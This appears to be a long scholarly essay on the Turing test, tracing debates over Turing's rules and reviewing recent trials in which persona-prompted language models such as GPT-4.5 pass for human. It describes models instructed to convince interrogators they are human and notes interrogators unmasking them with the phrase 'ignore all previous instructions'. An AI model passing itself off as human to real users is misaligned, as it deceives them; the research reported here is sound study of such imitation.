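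The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding became known as the ELIZA effect. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) describes a user who typed to ELIZA as Hamlet. The program repeated one of his earlier remarks, and seeing it next to what he had just typed gave him an idea about the play that he exclaimed he had never had before. ELIZA had put the two sentences together by chance, and the user had supplied the connection. Rapaport compares the effect to a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose viewers can hardly help seeing its moving triangles and circles as characters with motives.

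Turing described a similar feeling in 1948, when he wrote that people who play chess against a machine have a distinct sense of facing a living opponent. Gonçalves takes this as evidence that Turing understood the ELIZA effect before ELIZA existed. If so, his choice of ordinary judges looks risky, since they are the most susceptible to it. But his interrogator has some protection that ELIZA's users lacked, because she knows that one of the witnesses is a machine, can compare it with a human, and is trying to identify it.

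### Whether Turing barred scripted programs

Gonçalves holds Weizenbaum responsible for changing the question people think Turing asked from one about machine learning to one about human gullibility. Turing had asked whether a machine could learn enough to converse like a person, and allowed about fifty years for it. Weizenbaum published an article called "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent" in 1962, and in 1966 he called people's reactions to ELIZA a "striking form of Turing's test". In Gonçalves's account, Weizenbaum skipped the learning and asked how simple a program could be and still make people imagine intelligence, which took him four years. The Loebner contests, which keyword programs won year after year, then made this version of the test famous.

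This is historically plausible, though Weizenbaum may not have welcomed it. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that he objected when people treated ELIZA as a candidate for the Turing test.

Gonçalves also makes the stronger claim that Turing himself excluded programs like ELIZA by requiring that nobody engineer a machine specifically to pass. His main evidence is Turing's remark, from about 1951, that rigging a machine's experiences is a "gross form of cheating". He also cites a 1950 passage in which Turing expects human fallibility to take care of itself in a machine that learns, "without special 'coaching'".

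Turing sets no rule in either passage about which machines may play. His remark about cheating comes from a discussion of how to educate a machine, where a teacher who rigs the lessons cannot fairly claim that the machine has learnt something. The passage about coaching implies that coaching is unnecessary, not that it is forbidden. In the next sentence, which Gonçalves leaves out, Turing asks the reader to reconcile the passage with a point of view from earlier in the paper. He was apparently referring to his discussion of arithmetic, where a machine "programmed for playing the game" makes deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

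Other passages count against the claim. Turing would have liked to admit machines built by any technique, and he proposed teaching a machine only because writing the whole program by hand would be slow. According to Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, Turing said in the 1952 broadcast that the machine would be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear ...". He clearly hoped that a learning machine would win the game, but he did not exclude other kinds.

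A ban on special preparation would also be awkward to apply today, because researchers who run controlled tests usually prepare a language model for the game with a persona prompt, a set of instructions on what sort of person to play. In his history of the test, Gonçalves concluded that nobody had ever seen a practical Turing test, but a year later he wrote that language models now enable machines to pass. He could reconcile the two claims by saying that a model learns its language from text before anyone asks it to play. This distinction is sensible and separates language models from ELIZA, but Turing never made it. His game did not need it, because an interrogator could expose ELIZA by asking it to explain its last reply.

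### Friendly conversation and aggressive probing

An interrogator recognizes a program as a machine only if she tries to. In 2023 Dennett contrasted "friendly conversation" with "aggressive probing", and Rapaport has used the contrast to describe two kinds of judge. A credulous judge is an ordinary person who has a simple exchange with a program and does not distinguish it from a human being, perhaps because they are not interested in the question. An incredulous judge is an AI expert who runs a sophisticated experiment and can tell the difference, either from the program's language or because it lacks some feature of intelligence.

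Rapaport concludes that language models have passed with the general public but not yet with the sceptical experts. He thinks it would be better to ask whether any system has consistently passed many Turing tests with many judges. Asking whether one has passed "the" Turing test makes little sense to him, since there are only various tests of the same general kind.

He adds that judges compare a program with human beings even when no human witness takes part. A credulous judge compares it with ordinary people, and an incredulous judge with an ideal person who has most or all of the features that experts expect of intelligence. This helps explain why two people can read the same conversation and disagree. The stricter standard is flawed because most people would not meet it either. At the first Loebner contest, one judge took Cynthia Clay, a human witness, for a machine because she knew so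 much about Shakespeare. A judge who probes aggressively needs a human witness to show how real people cope with the same questions.

Rapaport's two types of judge leave out the most interesting type, which is Turing's interrogator. She has no special knowledge of machines and does her best to identify the machine, but she may fail. Rapaport's incredulous judge can, by definition, tell a machine from a person, so no machine could ever pass with that judge.

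The credulous type, on the other hand, is too broad. Rapaport holds that people who accept the AI-written summary at the top of a Google search have treated it as equal to a knowledgeable person's answer. But people can trust an answer without having any view about what produced it, as when they accept sums from a pocket calculator without taking it for a mathematician.

### A woman or any human being

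Readings of the test differ over whom the machine must imitate and who the other player is. In Turing's opening game a man tries to pass for a woman, and Turing then asks what will happen when a machine "takes the part of A in this game". Susan Sterrett and Saul Traiger, in papers published in 2000, read this literally, so the machine replaces the man and has to pass for a woman, and the other player is still a woman. On the standard reading, which Copeland, Moor and Gualtiero Piccinini defend, the machine only has to pass for a human being, and the other player may be of either sex.

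The literal reading fits Turing's opening pages best. "This game" is the one he has just described, between a man and a woman, and he asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly "as often" when a machine takes the man's part.

Most of the later evidence supports the standard reading. Copeland points out in his introduction to Turing's paper that when Turing restates the question, a man takes the part of B. In the 1952 broadcast the machine has to pretend to be a man, and in the talk of 1951 Turing describes the test as whether a computer can "imitate a brain". The sample questions of 1950 also fit this reading, because poetry, chess and addition would be odd subjects for an interrogator who wanted to know which player was the woman. Writers of the time often used "man" for any human being, so this evidence doesn't show that the other player has to be male, but it is hard to reconcile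 with a machine that poses as a woman.

Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called the opening game a red herring. Copeland disagrees, because on his reading the man's success rate in that game sets the pass mark for the machine.

Sterrett argues that the literal version is the better test. In it, the man and the machine both have to imitate something they are not, so both have to hold back their habitual answers and work out what a woman would say. She thinks this takes resourcefulness and favours humans less than a test of how closely a machine resembles them does.

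The interrogator would also behave differently in the literal version. If nobody tells her that a machine is playing, she has no reason to set difficult sums or look for a program's weak points. She would probe hard, but only for signs of a man.

Gonçalves thinks that Turing changed the players on purpose. His 2024 history counts four pairings in the 1950 paper: a man with a woman, a machine with a woman, a machine with a man, and a machine with another machine. He argues that in each case Turing was asking whether one player could imitate the intellectual stereotypes of the other's type well enough to deceive the interrogator, despite their physical differences. Everyone knew that a man could do this in a parlour game, and Turing's account of universal computers showed that one machine could imitate another. Only the pairings of a machine with a human being were in doubt. If Gonçalves is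 right, neither side can win the dispute over the official target, because there was never just one.

He traces the use of gender to Jefferson's lecture of 1949. Jefferson imagined placing a real tortoise beside one of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises. He expected the real animal to expose the artificial one, since he believed that male and female behaviour depends on sex hormones. In Turing's game, player B has the real tortoise's job of exposing the impostor, and the first impostor is a man who types like a woman without her hormones.

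This would have been a neat reply to Jefferson, but the evidence is circumstantial. Turing's paper quotes Jefferson's remark that no mechanism could "be charmed by sex", yet does not mention tortoises or hormones.

### Passing for a member of a group

The sociologist Harry Collins has used the game without a machine to study social groups. An outsider tries to pass for a member of a group, a real member answers the same questions, and a judge from the group has to say which is which.

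In experiments that Collins and his colleagues published in 2006, colour-blind people did well at passing for people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch did badly at passing for people who have it. Collins attributes the difference to how much relevant talk each group had heard. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, while hardly anyone grows up among people who talk about perfect pitch. He calls the colour-blind players' ability "interactional expertise", a command of a group's language that people can acquire without sharing its experience or practical skills. A language model is in a similar position, since it learns from what people have written about things it has never seen.

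An imitator's success also depends on how well the judges know what sets their own group apart. Otto Segersven has run such games in Finland for several years. In one, second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass for majority Finns. In another, a language model posed as a rock climber. It used the slang and got the facts right, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

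Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to have trouble passing for a Finn in Finnish, because models have far less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Finns also use AI more than most Europeans, so they might recognise its style. Before analysing the results, the researchers registered their prediction that the judges would do better than chance.

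In May 2026, 66 people signed up for the experiment and 36 completed it. Each played judge and witness at the same time. A judge typed a question, saw answers from another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 side by side, picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. Everyone did this at least three times before giving a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

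Researchers usually write the persona prompt themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's success is due to them. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write it instead. The prompt it produced describes a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, sometimes forgets details, and tries to seem ordinary rather than clever. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's, which may have helped the model.

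They scored the judges with the identification ratio, a measure from Collins's research: the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. Verdicts with the lowest confidence rating count as undecided. The ratio is 1 for judges who are always right and about 0 for judges who guess. In the final verdicts 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives a ratio of 0.03. The 178 verdicts on single questions gave −0.02. The judges did not do significantly better than chance, so the model passed by the standard the researchers had set.

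With only 36 final verdicts, that standard is lenient. The verdicts are statistically compatible with a true ratio as high as 0.36, which is the ratio for a judge who always makes a choice and is right 68 per cent of the time. The verdicts on single questions are better evidence, and are compatible with a ratio of no more than about 0.15, or being right 57 per cent of the time.

Segersven and Henttonen also sorted these 178 verdicts by the judges' reasons:

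| What the judge went by | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| What language models can and cannot do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Contact with the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who went by language did much worse than chance. In 23 verdicts they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. One judge asked both witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness, writing in slang and missing a comma, told the child not to stress about what other people think. The other recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge decided that the witness who used slang was the human, but it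 was the model.

In games between people, language had always been the most reliable clue, because outsiders gave themselves away by getting the local style wrong. The Finnish judges looked for the same clue in a machine because they assumed, from outdated knowledge, that a model writes only correct, formal Finnish. Judges who thought about what models can and cannot do had the best ratio, although it rested on few verdicts and fell just short of statistical significance. Knowledge of machines can apparently help a judge, as Turing's ban on experts assumed, but only if it is up to date.

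### Passing for one person

Wellyanto and colleagues made the person being imitated a specific individual. In their Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator spends up to ten minutes in a chat room with someone she knows well and an impersonator who also knows that person. The players have to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so she cannot identify her friend by asking what she gave him for his last birthday.

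The researchers first tried the game without a machine, on ten groups of three people who knew one another well. The interrogators identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Closeness seemed to help both the interrogators and the imitators. The interrogators in the closest group were wrong every time, while those in the next two closest groups were right every time.

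The researchers then built a system to impersonate their lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with no further training. They gave it the results of a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. His archive held 434,085 messages he had exchanged with other people between 2013 and 2024. Before each reply, the system retrieved the 50 extracts most relevant to the conversation, then typed at 40 words a minute.

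Twenty of the author's friends played against the system without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, the system took the author's place while a friend tried to impersonate him, and the interrogators chose the system seven times. In twenty rounds, the system played against the author himself, and the interrogators chose him thirteen times. Neither result is distinguishable from chance.

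When the researchers asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI. The system had often overdone the author's habits. Friends mentioned too many emojis and a "Yo bruh" that came up three times in the same form. One noticed that the system had let an insult pass, when the real man would have pushed back.

In 1950 Turing asked whether interrogators would decide wrongly as often with a machine as with a human impersonator. Here they were wrong in 7 of 20 rounds (35 per cent) when the system played against the author, and in 13 of 30 (43 per cent) when people impersonated one another. With so few rounds, the difference is too small to mean anything. The comparison is also rough, because the groups contained different people and the author was handling two chats at once. Still, the design is close to the literal reading of Turing's game, because the interrogator wonders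 which player is her friend and does not think to look for a machine.

The game gave the machine little chance to fail, because people could not reliably recognise their own friends in it. The most likely reason is the set topic, which, like the subject rule in the early Loebner contests, keeps the interrogator away from what she knows best. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, in which judges ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular volunteer. Current methods of imitation failed to convince judges who knew the volunteer but did far better with strangers. Turing's 1952 rule kept experts on machines off the jury but would have allowed the volunteer's friends.

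## Time limits, pass marks and measured results

A single interrogator may have guessed, so researchers collect many verdicts and turn them into a score. They must first decide whether each interrogator faces one witness or two, how many minutes she gets and what score counts as a pass. Turing gave figures only for his forecast, and teams have chosen differently, so one team can report that a model passed while another reports that a similar model failed, without either having made a mistake.

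### What 30 per cent and 50 per cent mean

In a three-party test, the interrogator must decide which of two witnesses is human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which she picks the machine. If she cannot tell the two apart, the machine wins half of the games on average, so 50 per cent is the natural pass mark.

Turing's forecast that interrogators would be wrong three times in ten gives a lower pass mark, at which they still identify the machine more than twice as often as they miss it.

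A two-party test has no natural mark of this kind, because an interrogator who says "human" to everyone gives every machine 100 per cent, and one who says "machine" to everyone gives every machine zero. A machine's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of real people whom the same interrogators judged. The philosopher Marco Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, calls the 50 per cent mark an absolute criterion and the comparison with human witnesses a relative one. He accepts both formats as valid.

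Turing's comparison with a man posing as a woman is a relative criterion too. If men deceived interrogators in 35 per cent of games, the machine would need to deceive them in 35 per cent.

### An experiment designed to find nothing

In 1995 the AI researchers Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that the game breaks one of the first rules psychologists learn, never to design an experiment to detect nothing. Experimenters usually start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that two groups do not differ, and look for evidence against it. Finding none does not confirm the hypothesis, because they may have looked in the wrong place or not hard enough.

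In the imitation game, a machine passes when interrogators find no difference between it and a person. The machine may be as good as a person, or the interrogators may have asked the wrong questions. Hayes and Ford pointed out that someone then has to say which questions would reveal a difference. That brings back the argument about what intelligence is, which Turing had hoped to avoid.

They also complained that the game cannot measure partial success. A man who sounded unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose, so a nearly perfect impersonator would score about as badly as a hopeless one. This is true if the interrogator notices every slip, but real interrogators miss many, and their scores vary by degree. In recent trials the same interrogators gave different programs win rates of 23, 38, 56 and 73 per cent, which is enough to rank the programs.

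Their point that interrogators learn, so that scores depend on when the test is run, has held up better. ELIZA struck some people as quite human in the 1960s, but Hayes and Ford noted that judges in the Loebner contests recognised many programs as machines as soon as they resembled ELIZA. For these reasons, and because a machine built to win would have to be "an artificial con artist", they wanted AI research to give up the test as a goal. They compared this goal with the early flying machines that had beaks and flapping wings.

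Experimenters can partly address the point about detecting nothing by entering a program that everyone agrees is poor and seeing whether the interrogators catch it. If they catch the poor program but not the good one, they were paying attention and the format gave them a fair chance to notice a difference of that size, though they could still have missed a smaller one. A team needs nearly 400 games per machine to measure a win rate to within five percentage points either way, and more than 1,000 to measure it to within three.

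### Eugene Goostman's ten judges

The best-known pass before language models came on 7 June 2014, sixty years after Turing's death, in a contest the University of Reading held at the Royal Society in London. The chatbot Eugene Goostman won. After five-minute conversations, 10 of the 30 judges took it for a human, according to Giunti's appendix. The organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

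Ten out of 30 is 33 per cent, just above the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. If two of those ten judges had decided the other way, the score would have been 27 per cent, too low to be announced as a pass. With so few verdicts, the true rate could be anywhere between about 17 and 53 per cent. A program that deceives only a quarter of judges on average would still fool ten or more out of 30 about one time in five. The same chatbot had scored 29 per cent at a similar contest at Bletchley Park in 2012, so the higher score need not mean it had improved.

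The organisers had also treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark. The program that reached his figure in 2014 fulfilled his prediction fourteen years late. Compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, 33 per cent looks like a failure, though 30 verdicts are too few to confirm even that.

### Language models in two-party tests

Language models brought much larger trials, the biggest of which was a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?". Over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of games against a bot. The bots therefore passed for human 40 per cent of the time, more than Turing's prediction required. They still fell well short by the relative criterion, because players must have recognised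 real people more than 68 per cent of the time to produce the overall average.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, then ran a public online test with several OpenAI models. Interrogators judged GPT-4, with its best prompt, to be human in 49.7 per cent of games, and real people in 66 per cent. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled follow-up with five-minute conversations, in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent.

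The title of that second study overstates its results. It rests on interrogators judging GPT-4 to be human about half the time. But they judged real people to be human significantly more often, so as a group they did distinguish the two.

A standard model from the psychology of perception can roughly convert these scores into expected results in a three-party test. In this model, each witness leaves an impression of humanness that varies from game to game along a bell curve, with the same spread for machines and people. In a two-party test, the interrogator says "human" when the impression is above some threshold. In a three-party test, she picks the witness who left the stronger impression. The machine's expected win rate is then Φ((z_m − z_h)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, and z_m and z_h are the values at which Φ equals the machine's and the humans'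 two-party scores.

Given pass rates of 22 per cent for ELIZA and 67 per cent for people, the formula predicts that ELIZA would win about 20 per cent of three-party games. When researchers later ran these games, it won 23 per cent. The formula predicts about 40 per cent for GPT-4, which would fulfil Turing's forecast but fall short of the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### The first three-party trials

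The first trials of language models in the three-party format produced far lower rates than that. Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games with ChatGPT-4, each with a different interrogator, and nine of the ten picked out the machine. If they had been guessing, nine or more would have been right only about once in 93 sets of ten games. The interrogators said they recognised the machine because its answers were more intelligent than the human's.

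A team that included Proudfoot ran a second trial, with GPT-4 Turbo. The trial had no time limit and followed Turing's instructions closely, including the use of a game between men and women as a benchmark. All but one of the participants identified the model. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives a detection rate of more than 90 per cent for older models in such trials.

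Giunti objected that Restrepo Echavarría's data were too limited to show that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. Ten games are enough to make it unlikely that the interrogators were guessing, but they show little else. A machine that wins 30 per cent of its games in the long run, as Turing forecast, would win one or none out of ten about 15 per cent of the time, so ten interrogators were too few to establish that the forecast had not come true. Goostman's 30 judges had likewise been too few to establish a pass.

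The interrogators' explanation is more informative than the score. Judges could recognize earlier programs by how little they knew, as when one asked PC Therapist about Muddy Waters. Interrogators recognized ChatGPT-4 because it answered too well, which Turing had expected of a computer only in arithmetic.

### 1,023 five-minute games

Jones and Bergen published the first large three-party trial as a preprint in spring 2025 and in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data. The 284 participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness.

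The interrogator saw two conversations side by side on a split screen. She wrote first, and everyone could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The machine's replies came after a short delay that depended on their length. After five minutes at most, she said which witness she thought was the human, how confident she was and why. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages, so a typical interrogator sent each witness about four.

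GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. The shorter one told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, explained the rules and listed recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played only with the short prompt. ELIZA served as a weak baseline that interrogators should be able to identify as a machine.

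| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

The percentages are win rates. With a persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real person nearly three times out of four. LLaMa's overall rate was close to chance, but the two groups' rates differed by almost twenty points. GPT-4o's 21 per cent rate means that interrogators correctly identified it as the machine 79 per cent of the time, not far from the detection rates in the small trials. Much of the apparent conflict between those trials and this one therefore comes from the persona.

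Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. Hayes and Ford had warned about this kind of criterion, which is easier to meet with less data. In the table, for example, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42 per cent of its games against Prolific workers. This was not significantly below chance because it played only 76 games, but the same win rate over 300 games would have been. Mitropolsky and colleagues avoid the problem in their game between programs by stating in advance how far from chance a result may be.

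Two of the results are positive findings rather than failures to detect a difference. Interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine in both groups, so they were not simply guessing. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is significantly above chance, so a lack of data cannot explain it.

"Indistinguishable" may not be the right word for GPT-4.5, because an interrogator who played against it and always chose the witness who seemed less human to her would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen accept that, in one sense, a model that differs so much from people has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ from one another, and that if any two of them competed as witnesses, one might well win more often because of personality or writing style. That is a reasonable defence of the word "pass", since Turing asked how often interrogators are wrong, not whether their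 errors follow a pattern.

### How much of the result belongs to the prompt

The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18. Jones and Bergen had chosen it after it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objected that the model had to be coached into the character and that the result was "still in no small part about the tricks". He grouped GPT-4.5 with ELIZA and Goostman.

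Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system, including ELIZA, runs on some human instructions. A language model without a prompt would lose simply because it would admit to being an AI, and developers could probably train the prompted behaviour into the model instead. They also argue that tricks alone cannot win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it competes against.

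The first of these replies is sound, but it means that the test is of the model together with its prompt, and that some of the credit for the pass belongs to the people who wrote the prompts and picked the best one. Bergen concedes this in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". That may already be changing, since the model in the Finnish study wrote most of its own persona prompt and still did as well as people.

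The reply about tricks is weaker. A trick only has to fool a person who has sent four short messages to a stranger for course credit, not one who is trying hard. The human witnesses also had no coaching. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have equalled the model if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

Marcus's comparison with Goostman is fair about the method, because both personas are young and give the judge reasons to forgive short or careless answers. But Goostman's age excused gaps in the program's knowledge, while the slang and shyness of the newer persona hide how much more a model like GPT-4.5 knows than the person it is imitating. Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would.

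### Fifteen minutes

Five minutes became the usual limit because of Turing's forecast, and critics could fairly say that such a short limit helps the machine. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the trial with a 15-minute limit and did not let interrogators stop early. The 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, played 396 games. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the earlier trial. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the new trial used GPT-5 instead. All the language models used the persona prompt.

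GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its 150 games, LLaMa 56 per cent of 151 and ELIZA 17 per cent of 95. Neither language model was below chance, and GPT-5 was only just significantly above it.

The 15-minute results are best compared with the five-minute games played by Prolific workers, in which LLaMa won 65 per cent and ELIZA 27 per cent. Both win rates were about ten points lower in the longer games. Either drop alone could be chance, but together they suggest that interrogators did slightly better. Extra time is the obvious reason, although these interrogators also played later and may have seen more text by language models in the meantime. Within the 15-minute games, interrogators were no more accurate when more messages were exchanged.

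GPT-5's result cannot show how GPT-4.5 would have done with three times as long. GPT-4.5, which had the best score in the study, is no longer available, so nobody can now check. Other researchers can still run the same LLaMa model because Meta released its parameters.

Fifteen minutes is still too short for some supporters of the test. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029, and they agreed on two-hour interviews. Each of three judges is to question the computer and three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and also be ranked at least as human as two of the three people. Each judge will have far more time to find a weakness than in any trial so far, but with only three judges, a single unusual one could decide the bet, much as two judges determined the headlines about Goostman.

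Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or several hours would be more demanding. Their ten-point drop cannot be used to predict the results of such tests, because a longer conversation helps only interrogators who use the extra time to ask harder questions.

### What the interrogators asked

Most interrogators asked only easy questions. In the five-minute study, they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61 per cent of games, and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent they asked whether the witness was human. They asked about knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing had illustrated with chess and addition, in only 12 per cent of games, and in 13 per cent they tested whether the witness knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the screen.

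The most successful interrogators said something strange. Some typed random keys or nonsense words. Others tried a known trick against language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, which can make a model drop the character it is playing. Joseph Weintraub recommended methods like these in 1991 for unmasking his own program, and the rules of the first Loebner contest forbade them. They were rare in the trial, so it is hard to say how well they work. Jones and Bergen note that they may only have been the habits of interrogators who were good at the game anyway.

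Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful. People have written a great deal about falling in love and feeling wind on the face, so a model has plenty of text to draw on. This weakens the idea, which French's work encouraged, that an interrogator should ask about bodily experience, though French himself would have asked about more obscure experiences than these.

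Interrogators' reasons for their verdicts had little to do with intelligence either. In 27 per cent of cases they cited the witness's language, such as a typing error, and in 23 per cent the flow of the conversation. Many reported only a feeling. Interrogators were most accurate when they considered how a witness handled questions, for example by always asking one back, or when they took ignorance of something any AI should know as a sign that the witness was probably human.

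Some interrogators applied the same logic to ELIZA and wrongly judged it human because it was sarcastic or seemed too rude for an AI. Judges in the 1990s contests had identified machines by their likeness to ELIZA, but thirty years later a few people took ELIZA for a human because it was so unlike ChatGPT. ELIZA's 23 per cent is therefore an imperfect check on attention, since an attentive interrogator who expected machines to be polite could still mistake it for a human.

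### Whether better judges would have caught the models

In the main trial, the undergraduates identified every machine more often than the Prolific workers did. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while Prolific workers asked more about emotions or invited the witness to say something taboo. But the undergraduates also did better with nearly every other type of question. Jones and Bergen think the reason may be shared knowledge, since a student can ask another student about places to have lunch on campus. Even so, the undergraduates judged GPT-4.5 with a persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human in 69 per cent of games.

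Within each group, nothing that participants reported about themselves consistently predicted their accuracy. People who knew more about language models did no better, and neither did people who used chatbots often. This does not show that experts would fail too, because the knowledge was self-reported and few participants can have studied the failures of such models for a living. Jones and Bergen did not test AI specialists as a separate group, offer prizes for correct verdicts or give interrogators feedback between rounds, and they suggest trying all three.

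Whether lay judges are a weakness depends on what the trial is meant to show. Turing wanted ordinary judges, so a trial with students and paid volunteers tests what he had in mind. It cannot support the broader claim that there is no difference between machine and human, and it does not answer Hayes and Ford's question of what would have happened if someone had looked harder.

Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. They gave six tasks to 636 people and 37 AI systems and collected 36,499 responses. Three tasks used language (describing an image, word association and conversation) and three used vision (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where a person will look). In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decided whether responses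 came from a person or a machine.

In these "Turing-like" tests, the judges worked from responses that the researchers had already collected, so they could not follow up an odd answer as Turing's interrogator can. But this format allowed a wider range of tasks and a larger sample. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, whereas here the researchers chose the tasks and could compare the same systems on each. According to a summary from Harvard, the aim was to measure whether a system could be told apart from people, not whether it was accurate, because a system can make the mistakes people make, or be right in a way that reveals it is a machine. Imitation scores had very little relation to the systems' performance on conventional benchmarks.

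Zhang and colleagues found that current systems come close to passing for people in language and vision when people are the judges. Even simple AI judges were better than the human ones at telling machines from people, because they could learn to detect differences in the answers that the human judges missed.

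## What a pass is taken to show

The San Diego trials measured how often interrogators chose the machine over the person. They did not settle what that choice shows about the machine, and people have since drawn very different conclusions from the same scores.

### Evidence that the machine thinks

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current language models have general intelligence, which they defined informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

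Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes much of Chen and colleagues' argument. They argue that nobody needs an exact threshold to recognise general intelligence, because there are clear cases to start from. People have it and a pocket calculator does not, although it beats everyone at sums. People also judge whether a colleague understands a problem without looking inside her head. They infer it from her behaviour, conversation and the problems she solves, and no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines, and add that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide.

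This is close to Moor's inductive reading, but with far more evidence. Passing the Turing test is one piece of that evidence, alongside work at the level of human experts, so a critic who shows that the interrogators asked dull questions weakens the case only slightly.

Some of Chen and colleagues' answers to objections are weaker than their main argument. Critics complain that a language model has no body, and they reply that people would still call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio. Daniel Story, a reader commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that this reply does not fit their definition. Controlling one's limbs is a human cognitive ability, so the alien might be intelligent without being able to do almost everything a human can.

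The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more serious difficulty in the same discussion. He accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but he thinks they must also consider everything they know about its source. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real. Once she learns that many people have spent a long time making convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough. Maudlin argues that good answers from an unaided human are evidence of intelligence, while the same answers from a computer built by a large team of engineers may not be. He would give more credit to an alien made of silicon, because it would presumably have evolved.

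Maudlin is right that the source of an answer matters, as it does when a hidden typist is working the machine. But his apple example favours his view, because "grown" describes how something came about. A plastic apple was not grown, however good it looks, but an artificial heart does pump. The dispute is about whether thinking is more like growing or more like pumping, and knowing that engineers built the machine does not settle it.

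The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also defend the idea that AI systems think, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). According to Rapaport, they recommend studying language models as psychologists study people. They also recognise that the reasons a model gives for an answer may have played no part in producing it.

This possibility affects Turing's oral examination, where the examiner asks the witness to justify a line of verse. Rapaport describes a case from the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who had asked ChatGPT about the pronouns in its translation of a text about the mathematician Vera T. Sós. The response was that it had used female pronouns because Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked how Fortnow knew that this was a real explanation and not just more word prediction. Fortnow replied that an oversimplified view of the model's reasoning was the best anyone could hope for,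 but that the model seemed to be making a good effort.

Rapaport adds that people, too, may invent reasons for their behaviour. Some patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated do this to explain odd behaviour, and perhaps everyone does it to some extent. But an invented reason can still show understanding. A witness who says that "a spring day" would not scan shows that he knows about metre, even if he was not thinking about it when he chose the line.

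### Evidence that the machine seems human

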